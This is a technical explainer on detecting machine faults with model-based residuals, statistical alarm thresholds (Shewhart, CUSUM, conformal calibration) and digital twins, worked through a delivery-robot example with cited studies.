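In the last row the robot drives at exactly the desired speed, but the residual remains. It is slightly larger than before because the motor now falls short by 10% of a larger command. The robot can also calculate the size of the fault from the residual. The command should have added 0.222 to the next speed, and the missing 0.022 is a tenth of that.

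In the middle row the robot has lost 0.10 metres per second, yet the residual is only 0.02. Each prediction starts from a speed that is already too low, so the residual shows only the shortfall of one step.

Noise can easily hide such a small residual. Suppose that the speed sensor typically has random errors of 0.02 metres per second and that bumps in the floor typically change the speed by 0.01 metres per second in each step. The residual of a healthy robot then scatters by about 0.027 around zero, which is more than the shift caused by the weak motor. Averaging ten residuals, or one second of data, reduces the scatter to about 0.004, which is small enough to reveal the fault. The scatter falls this much because each reading is used twice, once as a result and once, with the opposite sign, as the start of the next prediction, so most of its error cancels.

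### What a residual should ignore

Ideally, a residual responds to faults and to nothing else. Sheikhi and colleagues write it as a function $r(f, w, d, u)$ of the fault, the noise, the disturbance and the command, and set two conditions for the case without noise:

$$r(0, 0, d, u) \equiv 0 \quad \text{for all } u, d$$

$$r(f, 0, d, u) \not\equiv 0 \quad \text{for all } u, d$$

Whatever the commands and disturbances, the residual must stay at zero if the system is healthy and become nonzero at some point if it is faulty.

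Healthy behaviour can be pictured as the set of all histories of commands and measurements that a healthy system could produce. For the robot, the speed, the command and the next speed at each step are the coordinates of a point in space. All the healthy points lie on the plane where $v_{k+1} - 0.8\,v_k - 0.2\,u_k = 0$. The weak motor with a compensating controller gives the point (1.00, 1.11, 1.00), which lies off the plane, and the residual is proportional to the point's distance from the plane. No residual can be used to detect a fault that never takes the system outside its healthy set.

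The two conditions can conflict. A hill might reduce the robot's speed by 0.022 metres per second in each step, just as the weak motor does. Both effects enter the equation at the same place, so any calculation that cancels the hill's effect also cancels the motor's. If the slope can change arbitrarily from step to step, more data from the speed sensor won't separate the two. A tilt sensor would, because the slope would then be a known input instead of an unknown disturbance.

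### Observers, innovations and parity relations

The robot measures its only state directly, but most machines have states that no sensor measures, such as the temperature inside a motor. A residual for such a machine has to use either an estimate of the unmeasured state or a calculation in which that state cancels out.

An observer takes in every command and measurement and runs a copy of the model alongside the machine. At each step it predicts the measurement and uses part of the error to correct its estimate $\hat{x}$:

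$$\hat{x}_{k+1} = A\hat{x}_k + Bu_k + K\,(y_k - C\hat{x}_k)$$

The term in brackets is the residual, which is the observer's output. The gain $K$ determines how strongly each measurement corrects the estimate. The next table shows the effect of the gain when the robot's motor suddenly drops to 90%, the command stays at 1.11, and there is no noise.

| Gain $K$ | Final residual (m/s) | Checks until the residual reaches 90% of its final size |
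|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.022 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.056 | 5 |
| 0 | −0.111 | 11 |

With a gain of 0.8, the observer restarts from the measured speed at every check and reproduces the one-step residual. With a gain of zero, it is a free-running simulation, with no correction from the measurements. The residual is then five times as large as the one-step residual, but takes longer to recover from a bump or a wrong starting speed. Where the system's structure allows it, engineers choose the matrices of an unknown input observer so that disturbances also cancel out of the estimation error.

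A Kalman filter is an observer that also takes in the expected size of the random disturbances and of the sensor noise, and calculates its gain from them. Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, gives the steps of each cycle:

1. The filter predicts the next state from its latest estimate and the command.
2. It converts this into a predicted measurement and subtracts that from the actual one. The difference is called the innovation.
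3. It corrects the predicted state by the innovation multiplied by the gain.

The output is the series of innovations and their expected variance. If the model is correct, the innovations average zero and are "white", meaning that no value is correlated with any earlier one. A wrong model adds errors that follow a pattern.

With the robot's noise figures above, the calculated gain corresponds to a $K$ of about 0.25. The weak motor then shifts the innovations by about −0.05, and they normally scatter by about 0.024. A single innovation is therefore clearer evidence of the fault than a single one-step residual, but over many checks an average of one-step residuals reveals the fault about equally well.

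A parity relation takes in a short window of past commands and measurements and combines them so that the unknown starting state drops out. Gustafsson (2005), in *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*, stacks the measurements in the window into a vector $Y$ and the commands into a vector $U$. Without noise, disturbances or faults,

$$Y = \mathcal{O}x + HU$$

where $x$ is the state at the start of the window, and $\mathcal{O}$ and $H$ follow from the model. The engineer chooses a matrix $W$ for which $W^T\mathcal{O} = 0$, and the output is the residual

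$$r = W^T(Y - HU)$$

For two successive speed readings of the robot, $\mathcal{O}$ has the entries 1 and 0.8, so $W$ can have the entries −0.8 and 1. This gives the one-step residual again, $y_{k+1} - 0.8\,y_k - 0.2\,u_k$.

The same formula appears twice because the two designs are closely related. Gustafsson shows that the prediction errors of a Kalman filter over such a window can also serve as a parity relation, and considers the two designs more or less equivalent. Sheikhi and colleagues recommend designing the residual as a parity relation, which is simpler, and then running it as an observer, which needs only a small update for each new measurement.

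### Finding the faulty part

The robot's single residual shows that there is a fault but doesn't identify it. If the motor is healthy but the speed sensor reads 10% low, the controller raises the command to 1.11 to bring the reading up to 1.0. The equation predicts a reading of 1.022, so the residual is −0.022, the same as for the weak motor. But this robot is actually driving at 1.11 metres per second, faster than it should.

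Fault isolation, or finding out which part is faulty, requires residuals that respond differently to different faults. If the robot can also measure its position, for example with a camera, it can subtract the distance implied by the speed reading from the distance it travels in each tenth of a second.

| Fault | Speed residual (m/s) | Distance residual (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Motor at 90% | −0.022 | 0 |
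| Speed sensor reads 10% low | −0.022 | +0.011 |

A camera is unlikely to locate the robot to within a centimetre, so the robot would have to add up the distance over several seconds.

Engineers call a set of residuals with different sensitivities a bank of filters. To design each filter, they treat the faults it should ignore as extra disturbances. Sheikhi and colleagues note that a bank can easily handle several faults at once, but that a full bank, with a separate filter for each fault, needs at least as many measurements as faults.

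Where this isn't possible, the direction of the residuals can identify the fault. Gustafsson models an electric motor that measures its angle and speed every 0.4 seconds. One residual checks the new angle and the other checks the new speed. In his equations, a constant voltage fault of size 1 shifts the angle residual by +0.07 and the speed residual by +0.33. A constant offset of size 1 in the speed sensor shifts them by −0.33 and +0.33. Both faults shift the speed residual by the same amount, so the system needs the angle residual to distinguish them. A fault twice as large moves both residuals twice as far in the same direction, so the system can identify a fault without knowing its size. In theory, two residuals can distinguish any number of faults if only one occurs at a time and each has its own direction.

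Noise makes the directions harder to identify. Gustafsson, in *Statistical Signal Processing Approaches to Fault Detection*, simulates the same motor with a voltage fault followed by a sensor fault. Residuals designed without regard to noise identify both faults when the measurements are perfect, but quite small measurement errors make the diagnosis more or less random. A design that accounts for noise chooses correctly between the two faults with a probability of 0.995, calculated on the assumption that the noise is normally distributed and the model is correct. A longer window of data makes confusing the faults much less likely, but it delays detection because it takes longer to fill with data from after the fault.

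Willsky describes a method that runs several Kalman filters at once, each based on a different hypothesis. The robot might have one filter for a healthy motor and one for a motor at 90%. The probability $p_i$ of each hypothesis $H_i$ then changes with every measurement according to Bayes' rule:

$$p_i(k+1) = \frac{p(y_{k+1} \mid H_i)\;p_i(k)}{\sum_j p(y_{k+1} \mid H_j)\;p_j(k)}$$

A hypothesis gains probability when its filter predicts the measurements better than the other filters do. After a long healthy period, the probability of a weak motor is almost zero, so it rises only slowly when the motor weakens. Rounding can set it to exactly zero, and no later evidence can then raise it. Willsky therefore keeps every probability above a small minimum, which in his applications was between 0.001 and 0.00001. A motor at 92% fits neither hypothesis exactly, and the method favours the closer one.

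### Probing for hidden faults

The weak motor's residual is always −0.02 times the command, so it is zero while the robot stands still, and a motor that fails overnight can't be detected until the robot moves in the morning. A constant command can also make different faults look the same. A residual of −0.022 at a command of 1.11 could mean that the motor delivers 90% of every command, or that it always delivers 0.11 less than the command. If the robot halves its command, the residual shrinks to −0.011 in the first case and stays at −0.022 in the second.

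Active fault diagnosis means choosing commands that make faults easier to detect or distinguish. For example, a vehicle can brake firmly where there is nothing to hit, to reveal worn brakes. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) describes a weak actuator the same way as the robot's motor, by multiplying its command by a factor between 0 and 1. It designs the command that probes for faults together with the observer's gain.

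Some methods look for a command that guarantees a correct diagnosis as long as the noise stays within known bounds. They calculate the range of measurements that each possible condition could produce and choose a command for which the ranges don't overlap. For example, given a command $u$ with its speed controller switched off, a healthy robot settles at a speed of $u$ and one with the weak motor at $0.9u$. If the sensor is accurate to within 0.02 metres per second and nothing else disturbs the robot, the ranges don't overlap when the difference between the two speeds, $0.1u$, is more than 0.04, so any command above 0.4 is enough.

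The search is much harder for more complicated machines. Sheikhi and colleagues explain that it usually leads to optimisation problems in which an algorithm can get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. They also point out that if a linear model is exact, the choice of command doesn't affect how well a system can estimate a fault that simply adds an offset, so probing doesn't help in that case. A probe also interrupts the machine's normal work, and it has to be safe even if the suspected fault is real.

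### Steering faults in a test car

The same ambiguity between an offset and a loss of strength occurs in automated cars. The steering may have a constant bias, or it may turn the wheels by only a fraction of the requested angle. *Robust Fault Estimation With Structured Uncertainty* (van der Ploeg, Oliveira et al., 2025) shows how to estimate both faults at once in cars that cannot rely on a driver to take over.

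The method first uses a filter to estimate the combined effect of the two faults from the steering command and from measurements of the car's sideways speed, its rate of turn, and its position and heading in the lane. The filter cancels the effect of the road's curvature, which acts as an unknown disturbance. A regression then compares the recent residuals with the recent steering commands. The part of the residual that varies with the command gives the loss of strength, and the constant part gives the bias. This works only while the steering command varies, so on a long straight road the car might have to make small steering movements to tell the faults apart.

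Sheikhi and colleagues report that in tests on a Renault Grand Scenic, the method estimated both faults within 0.15 seconds, much faster than a human driver typically reacts. One of the survey's authors also worked on the car, and the survey gives no false-alarm rate for it. Results in other machines are weaker. For a type of chip-handling robot arm, the smallest detectable tilt is about 2 degrees (0.035 radians), according to the survey, which is far too large to detect tilts of a few thousandths of a radian.

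### When the model is wrong

Chen considers model errors the most important weakness of the approach, because they can cause so many false and missed alarms that the check becomes useless. Faults that develop slowly are especially easy to miss, since their effect may at first be smaller than the model's error.

For example, a heavy parcel might make the delivery robot respond more slowly, so that its true equation is

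$$v_{k+1} = 0.85\,v_k + 0.15\,u_k$$

At a steady speed the residual is still zero. But when the robot starts from rest with a command of 1.0, its next speed is 0.15, while the model, which doesn't account for the parcel, predicts 0.20. The residual is −0.05, more than twice as large as the weak motor's, although nothing is broken. If the robot ignores residuals of up to 0.05 to avoid this false alarm, it will also miss a motor at 80% when driving steadily at 1.0 metre per second.

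Cars have the same problem. Van der Ploeg and colleagues explain that passengers and luggage change a car's mass, and that tyre pressure and weather change its grip. A filter with the wrong values can then report a steering fault in a healthy car. *Real-time Fault Estimation for a Class of Discrete-Time Linear Parameter-Varying Systems* (2021) shows that speed matters too, using a simulated steering offset of 0.1 degrees. A filter designed for a fixed speed of 19 metres per second responded to the offset but did not converge to the right value when the car's speed varied. A filter that adjusted its equations to the changing speed estimated the offset exactly, but only without measurement noise.

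A system can adjust its model in this way only for quantities it can measure. For the others, engineers use robust designs, which limit the effect of model errors on the residual. Van der Ploeg and colleagues choose a set of $n$ simulated cars with different values for the uncertain quantities. They feed each one steering and road data from healthy driving and calculate the residual $r_j$ that a candidate filter $N$ would produce for car $j$. None of the cars has a fault, so every nonzero residual comes from a model error. An optimisation then finds the filter with the smallest such residuals, either on average or for the worst car:

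$$\min_N \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert r_j \rVert^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_N \max_j \lVert r_j \rVert^2$$

Without further conditions, the best filter would always output zero. The optimisation therefore also requires that, under the standard model of the car, the filter canc
els disturbances and gives the correct value for a constant steering fault.

Sheikhi and colleagues describe robustness and sensitivity as inherently conflicting aims, because a filter that responds less to model errors often responds less to faults as well. More sensitivity is lost when model errors and faults affect the residual in similar ways. The parcel affects the robot's residual only while the speed and the command differ, whereas the weak motor also affects it in steady driving. The robot could therefore ignore its residuals for two seconds after every change of command. It would then detect a motor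 at 90% without false alarms from the parcel, but detection could take up to two seconds longer and might never happen on a route where the robot constantly stops and starts.

Robust designs also depend on the data that engineers use to prepare them. If none of the simulated cars is fully loaded, the filter may give a false alarm when a real car carries a full load. Engineers can also estimate the model from recordings of the real machine, which helps when they don't know the physics well enough to write the equations. But the machine has to be free of faults during the recordings, because any fault would become part of the model and produce no residual later.

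## Deciding when a deviation counts as a failure

If the alarm threshold is low, noise in a healthy robot will often exceed it and cause false alarms. If it is high, a real fault may last a long time before it triggers an alarm. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) describes the balance as a choice of which mistake is more tolerable. A lasting fault will almost always trigger an alarm eventually, so missing a fault often means detecting it too late to prevent damage.

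A simplified residual for the delivery robot shows how the balance works. Its sign is reversed so that a shortfall in speed counts as positive. The residual averages zero when the robot is healthy and 0.02 metres per second when a motor is weak. The noise is normally distributed and independent from one check to the next. Its standard deviation $\sigma$, or typical size, is 0.02 metres per second, the same as the shift caused by the weak motor.

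### Testing one sample at a time

A single-sample test compares each residual with a fixed threshold and ignores all earlier residuals. A common threshold is three standard deviations:

$$\text{alarm if } r_k > 3\sigma = 0.06$$

In a healthy robot, the noise exceeds this threshold with a probability of 0.00135, so a false alarm occurs on average about every 740 samples, or every 74 seconds at ten samples a second. With the weak motor, the noise only has to exceed 0.04, or two standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.0228. The alarm then takes about 44 samples on average, or 4.4 seconds. Statisticians call the average number of samples until an alarm the average run length.

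*New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (Antzoulakos and Rakitzis, 2010) lists an average of 370.4 samples between false alarms for a three-sigma test, and 43.90 samples to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The test raises an alarm when a value is too low as well as too high, which doubles the false alarms but barely changes the detection delay.

Individual delays vary widely. In the same table, the standard deviation of the run length is almost as large as its average. For the robot, half of weak motors would trigger an alarm within about 30 samples, but one in ten would take more than 100. If the robot had only two seconds before the weak motor caused harm, the test would miss the fault 63% of the time.

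The test comes from factory quality control, where Shewhart introduced control charts in 1931, according to Basseville and Nikiforov's *Detection of Abrupt Changes*. For a factory that measures one part an hour, one false alarm every 740 measurements is about one a month, which is no great burden. The robot takes 740 measurements in little more than a minute, so it would raise a false alarm about that often.

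### Adding up small deviations

A single residual of 0.04 is unremarkable, but ten in a row are strong evidence of a fault. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, takes account of such runs by adding up the residuals:

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + r_k - a), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

$$\text{alarm if } S_k > h$$

The test subtracts the allowance $a$ from every residual, and $h$ is the alarm level. The robot can use an allowance of 0.01 and an alarm level of 0.10. While the robot is healthy, each step lowers the sum by 0.01 on average, but the maximum in the formula keeps the sum from going below zero. With the weak motor, each step raises the sum by 0.01 on average, so the sum reaches 0.10 after about ten samples.

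In this made-up run, the motor weakens after the fourth sample:

| Sample | Residual | Residual minus allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 2 | −0.015 | −0.025 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 4 | −0.008 | −0.018 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 6 | 0.008 | −0.002 | 0.019 |
| 7 | 0.044 | 0.034 | 0.053 |
| 8 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.060 |
| 9 | 0.002 | −0.008 | 0.052 |
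| 10 | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.081 |
| 11 | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.099 |
| 12 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.114 (alarm) |

No residual in the table reaches 0.06, so the single-sample test would have raised no alarm.

The allowance is half the shift that the robot should detect, because a residual of exactly that size is equally likely with and without the fault. Basseville and Nikiforov measure the evidence in a residual by the logarithm of the ratio between its two probability densities. For a shift $\nu$, that is

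$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{fault}}(r)}{p_{\text{healthy}}(r)} = \frac{\nu}{\sigma^2}\left(r - \frac{\nu}{2}\right) = 50\,(r - 0.01)$$

The CUSUM is therefore a running total of the log-likelihood ratio, divided by 50. When it reaches 0.10, the residuals since it was last at zero are about 150 times ($e^5$) as likely with the fault as without it. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, states that an allowance of half the shift gives the shortest average delay for that shift among all charts with the same average time between false alarms.

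The robot's CUSUM has an allowance of 0.5 standard deviations and an alarm level of 5 standard deviations. For these settings, a table from the statistics-software company SAS lists run lengths of 930.89 samples between false alarms and 10.38 samples to detect a shift of one standard deviation. At ten samples a second, the robot would raise a false alarm about every 93 seconds and detect a shift of that size in about one second.

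Murguia and Ruths point out that a fair comparison requires tuning both tests to the same false alarm rate. With an alarm level of about 0.095, the CUSUM would run 740 samples between false alarms, the same as the single-sample test, and would still detect the weak motor in about ten samples.

The advantage depends on the size of the fault:

| Shift in the residual | Single-sample test, average samples to alarm | CUSUM, average samples to alarm |
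|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 740 | 931 |
| 0.01 | 161 | 38 |
| 0.02 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 0.04 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.06 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The single-sample test detects the largest shift slightly faster. SAS's *XCHART Statement* recommends the CUSUM for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. A robot can run both tests, but it then gets false alarms from both.

A simpler way to use several samples is to require more than one large residual, as Schwenger's rule for comparing two speed readings does. Antzoulakos and Rakitzis include a test that raises an alarm when two successive values are more than 1.781 standard deviations from the mean, on the same side. It causes as few false alarms as their three-sigma test, but detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 26 samples instead of 44. Rules of this kind cause more false alarms when engineers add them to an existing threshold without raising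 that threshold. The Western Electric rules from 1956 reduce the delay to about 9 samples, but false alarms come every 95 samples instead of every 370.

### What fewer false alarms cost

A robot that stopped for a false alarm every minute and a half would be useless. According to SAS's table, raising the CUSUM's alarm level from 0.10 to 0.12 extends the average interval between false alarms to 2,553 samples, or more than four minutes. The detection delay grows only from 10.4 to 12.4 samples.

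An approximation by Siegmund, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses, shows how this continues. For a shift of one standard deviation and an allowance of half that, the average run lengths are approximately

$$L_{\text{healthy}} = 2\,(e^{b} - b - 1), \qquad L_{\text{fault}} = 2\,(e^{-b} + b - 1), \qquad b = \frac{h}{\sigma} + 1.166$$

With the robot's settings, these give 938 and 10.3 samples, close to the values in the table. The time between false alarms grows exponentially with the alarm level, while the delay grows only in proportion. The single-sample test has no such advantage:

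| Average time between false alarms | Single-sample threshold | Average delay | CUSUM alarm level | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 s (single-sample), 93 s (CUSUM) | 0.060 | 4.4 s | 0.10 | 1.0 s |
| 1 hour | 0.081 | 82 s | 0.17 | 1.8 s |
| 1 day | 0.094 | 17 min | 0.24 | 2.4 s |

These figures depend on the noise being normal and independent. A robot that hits a kerb now and then will have extreme residuals far more often than a normal distribution predicts, so the last row is especially uncertain. Errors that persist from one sample to the next, for instance on a long stretch of gravel, can raise the CUSUM when there is no fault. Engineers can check the false alarm rate on recordings of healthy operation, but confirming a rate of one a day takes many days of recordings.

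False alarms also add up across tests. To detect shifts in either direction, a robot needs a second sum for negative residuals. If the two sums have average run lengths $L^+$ and $L^-$, the run length $L$ of the pair follows from

$$\frac{1}{L} = \frac{1}{L^+} + \frac{1}{L^-}$$

Two sums that each give a false alarm every 930 samples therefore give one every 465 samples together, which agrees with SAS's table for two-sided tests. The intervals for one sum and for a pair are sometimes confused in published settings. *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (2019) gives upper and lower limits of 4.095 standard deviations for a false alarm every 370 samples, but by SAS's figures that is the interval for one sum, and the average for the pair would be about half as long. A robot with 50 independent single-sample tests, each giving a false alarm every 740 samples, would have a false alarm about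 every 1.5 seconds.

When several sensors measure related quantities, one test can cover all of them. Murguia and Ruths combine a vector of residuals $r_k$ into a single distance, $r_k^T \Sigma^{-1} r_k$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the residuals. With $m$ sensors, this distance averages $m$ in a healthy system, so a CUSUM test on it needs an allowance above $m$. With a smaller allowance, the sum would grow until it raised an alarm even if nothing was wrong.

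### Setting a threshold from successful runs

Engineers often don't know the distribution of a deviation score, especially one from a learned model. Conformal calibration avoids the need for it by setting the threshold directly from recorded runs. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, use it for a robot that learned surgical movements from human demonstrations. The procedure has three steps:

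1. Record $N$ successful runs of the system.
2. Find the highest deviation score in each run.
3. Sort these $N$ maximum scores from smallest to largest and choose the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the target false alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 99 successful runs and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum score, since $100 \times 0.95 = 95$. Four of the recorded runs scored higher.

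This works because, if a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the 99, its maximum score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5%. The threshold must be based on each run's maximum rather than on individual scores because the robot checks its score many times per run. If 5% of individual scores exceeded the threshold, almost every long run would cause an alarm.

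Huang and colleagues calibrated with 19 successful runs per task, the smallest number that allows a 5% target. The threshold is then the score at position $20 \times 0.95 = 19$, counting up from the lowest, which is the highest score in any of the runs.

The guarantee is an average over the sets of runs engineers might record. With 19 runs, the threshold has about a one in seven chance of being so low that the true false alarm rate exceeds 10%. With 99 runs, the chance falls to about one in forty. When Huang and colleagues trained their detector four times from different random starting points, its false alarm rate averaged 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points.

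Conformal calibration does not guarantee how many failures the system will detect. A score made of random numbers would meet the 5% false-alarm target but detect only 5% of failures. Huang and colleagues tested several scores, all with the same calibration, on 320 failed and 80 successful runs. One score measured how poorly the view from the robot's wrist camera fitted the learned model. It detected 95.6% of the failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of the successful runs. Another used the same model but measured how uncertain its predictions were for a fixed camera, and it detected only 1.6% of the failures. Engineers therefore have to test scores on failures to find out which are useful.

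The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new run with any recorded run would not change the statistics. A new floor, a different camera position or a longer route can break this condition. On a longer route, the score has more time to reach an unusual peak, so false alarms become more frequent even if the robot works as well as before. The source of the calibration runs matters too. In the surgical tests, the typical maximum score was 2.2% to 8.4% lower when the robot worked by itself than in human demonstrations, so a threshold based on the demonstrations would probably have been too high and missed more failures.

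### When failures are rare

Even a detector with good error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 2% of a robot's runs fail, and that its detector catches 90% of failures and gives a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Successful runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

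Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are real. Successful runs are so much more common than failed ones that the 5% of them that set off false alarms outnumber the 90% of failed runs that are detected. An alarm still raises the probability of a failure from 2% to 27%, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.2%.

Detecting every failure would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 27% to 29%, while reducing the false alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 65%. A second detector with the same error rates could also check each alarm. If its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 16 real alarms and 2 or 3 false ones would remain. But two detectors that use the same camera are unlikely to be independent, because glare or dirt could affect both.

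Test results can hide this problem because tests usually include a much higher proportion of failures than normal use does. In Huang and colleagues' tests, four-fifths of the runs were failures, so more than 99% of the alarms with the wrist camera were real. If only 2% of runs failed, the same error rates would give about 19 real alarms and 25 false ones in 1,000 runs.

Whether that many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the robot pauses for two seconds and checks again, catching 19 failures is worth 25 unnecessary pauses. If a surgeon has to take over each time, people may soon start to ignore the alarms.

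### Thresholds that depend on the situation

A fixed threshold has to allow for the noisiest part of a task, so it is too lenient during the rest of it. A heavy parcel disturbs the delivery robot's residual only while the robot's speed is changing, so the robot could use a higher threshold then and a lower one at constant speed. It would still detect large faults while its speed is changing, and could detect smaller ones the rest of the time.

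Conformal calibration needs a separate set of successful runs for each situation. A 5% false-alarm target in each of ten situations requires at least 190 runs in total, and reliable thresholds require many more. If the robot uses several thresholds in one run, their false-alarm rates can add up, so ten thresholds at 5% each could cause false alarms in up to half of the runs.

Thresholds that change over the course of a task are not always better than constant ones. Huang and colleagues compared the two. With their best score, changing thresholds eliminated false alarms on the test runs but reduced detection from 95.6% to 87.5%. With a score that measured how varied the robot's possible next actions were, changing thresholds raised false alarms from none to 17.5% of successful runs, despite the 5% target, and reduced detection from 29.4% to 10.0%.

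A fault can also make the robot misidentify its situation. For instance, engineers might raise the threshold along with the motor command, because the model is less accurate at high power. But when a motor weakens, the speed controller compensates with a higher command, so the fault would raise the threshold. A safer threshold depends only on information that the fault can't affect, such as the parcel's weight from the warehouse or the slope on a map.

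### Recalibration and slow decline

Machines change as they age, so a threshold that was right for a new robot may cause constant false alarms a year later. Regular recalibration prevents this, but it can also make the system treat a growing fault as normal.

Suppose the robot recalculates its normal residual every night from that day's deliveries, while its motor loses 1% of its original strength each week. The residual moves by about 0.0003 metres per second from one day to the next, roughly a seventieth of the noise, so the test raises hardly any more alarms than before. After ten weeks the motor is at 90% of its original strength, a drop that a CUSUM using the original baseline would detect in about a second. The recalibrated test is unlikely to detect it because it compares the motor only with its condition the day before. After half a year the motor is at about 75%, and the first sign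 of trouble may be that the robot gets stuck on a ramp.

Using only successful runs for recalibration doesn't prevent this, because the speed controller hides the fault and every run still counts as successful.

Recalibrating the threshold using only runs without an alarm causes the opposite problem. If 5% of healthy runs trigger a false alarm and the system discards them, it sets the next 5% threshold from the lower 95% of healthy scores. About 10% of healthy runs then exceed the new threshold, and about 14% do after another round of recalibration. People need to check the runs with alarms and put the healthy ones back into the calibration data.

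*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviews simulations that engineers keep in step with a real machine by feeding them its data. It treats validating the model, detecting drift and adapting the model as separate tasks. Separating these tasks would also help the robot, which could update its baseline every night but keep the original, and alert an engineer when the two differ by more than 0.01 metres per second. At a decline of 1% a week, the alert would come after about five weeks, with the motor still at 95%. New tyres might cause the same alert, so someone would have to inspect the robot before accepting the new baseline.

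## Running a simulation alongside the system

Some machines, such as vehicles that move through water, behave in ways that a few equations can't describe well. For these machines, engineers can run a full simulation alongside the real system and use the simulated output as the expected state.

### Two runs of the same commands

*A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* (Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes running a simulation alongside a remotely operated underwater vehicle. The Stonefish simulator models the vehicle's mass, buoyancy, drag and thrusters. Software sends each command to both the vehicle and the simulation, subtracts the simulated readings from the real ones, and combines the differences into a single distance, much as Murguia and Ruths do for several sensors. If the distance exceeds a threshold, one language model describes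 the deviation and another discusses possible causes with the human operator, who decides what to do.

Engineers have to choose which command to send to the simulation. The delivery robot's speed controller receives a target of 1.0 metre per second and raises the motor command to 1.11 to compensate for the weak motor. If the simulation receives the target and has its own speed controller, the real and simulated robots both drive at 1.0 metre per second and their positions match. The fault shows only in the motor commands, which are 1.11 for the real robot and 1.00 for the simulated one. If the simulation receives the real robot's motor command instead, it predicts a speed of 1.11 metres per second, which differs from the real robot's 1.0.

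The two outputs also have to refer to the same moment. Suppose the robot starts from rest with a command of 1.0 and its readings arrive one check late. After a tenth of a second, the simulated speed is 0.20, but the late reading is still zero. That gap is twice the largest gap the weak motor causes at this command.

*RoboBuilder* (2026), which tests robots designed by AI agents, aligns each real run with its simulation at the moment movement begins. In twelve attempts to cross a course, two scores separated successes from failures. One was the difference in final progress between the real and simulated runs, which was zero for successes and between 0.14 and 0.86 for failures. The other was dynamic time warping, which matches points on two curves even if one lags behind the other. Correlation did not separate successes from failures, presumably because a robot that stops short can still follow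 the shape of its simulated run until it stops.

Such alignment can hide faults. A robot that waits five seconds before it moves would look normal if the comparison starts with its first movement. Dynamic time warping also hides much of the weak motor's effect, because the delivery robot passes through the same positions as its simulation, only later. For this reason, Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, prefer scores that compare physical machines with their simulations at the same instant.

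### Sixty seconds without a correction

A free-running simulation receives no measurements after the start, like an observer with a gain of zero. With the command fixed at 1.0 and no speed controller, it predicts 1.0 metre per second while the robot with the weak motor drives at 0.9, a gap five times as large as the one-step residual. The predicted and actual positions drift apart by 10 centimetres every second, so after 60 seconds they differ by about 6 metres.

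Small inaccuracies in the simulation also add up over time. If the simulated motor is 2% too strong, the simulation predicts 1.02 metres per second for a healthy robot that actually moves at 1 metre per second, and the positions differ by 1.2 metres after a minute. An alarm threshold of 2 metres would detect the weak motor after about 20 seconds, but it would also cause a false alarm on every trip longer than 100 seconds.

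Regularly resetting the simulation to the measured position and speed stops this growth. The next table shows the position gap just before each reset, assuming the measurements are exact.

| Time between resets | Gap with the weak motor (cm) | Gap with a healthy robot and a 2% error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 s | 6 | 1 |
| 10 s | 96 | 19 |
| 60 s | 596 | 119 |

The fault always causes a gap about five times as large as the calibration error does, but frequent resets make both gaps too small to measure. If the robot can locate itself to within 10 centimetres, its position shows almost no evidence of either when the simulation resets every second. With resets every 10 seconds, a threshold of 50 centimetres detects the weak motor and ignores the calibration error.

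The gap needs about 5.4 seconds to reach that threshold. If the motor weakens 5 seconds before a reset, the reset erases the gap, which then has to build up again, so detection takes more than 10 seconds. Starting a new ten-second simulation every second avoids this delay, but the robot must then run ten simulations at once.

Another way to allow for calibration errors is to run the simulation many times with slightly different settings. One of Mertens and Denil's scores divides the gap between prediction $P_i$ and measurement $D_i$ by the standard deviation of the simulated results:

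$$d_i = \frac{|P_i - D_i|}{\sigma_{P,i}}$$

If the simulated motor strength varies with a standard deviation of 2%, the simulated positions have a standard deviation of 1.2 metres after a minute. The weak motor's gap of 6 metres is then five standard deviations, and a threshold of three would detect it. But if the motor weakens only after the first minute, the gap starts from zero when the standard deviation is already 1.2 metres and still growing. The gap would take another 90 seconds to reach three standard deviations.

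### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation of one particular real system, kept up to date with data from that system. *Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the formal concept to a 2002 presentation by Michael Grieves, and the practice to NASA's simulations in the 1960s, which helped bring the Apollo 13 crew home.

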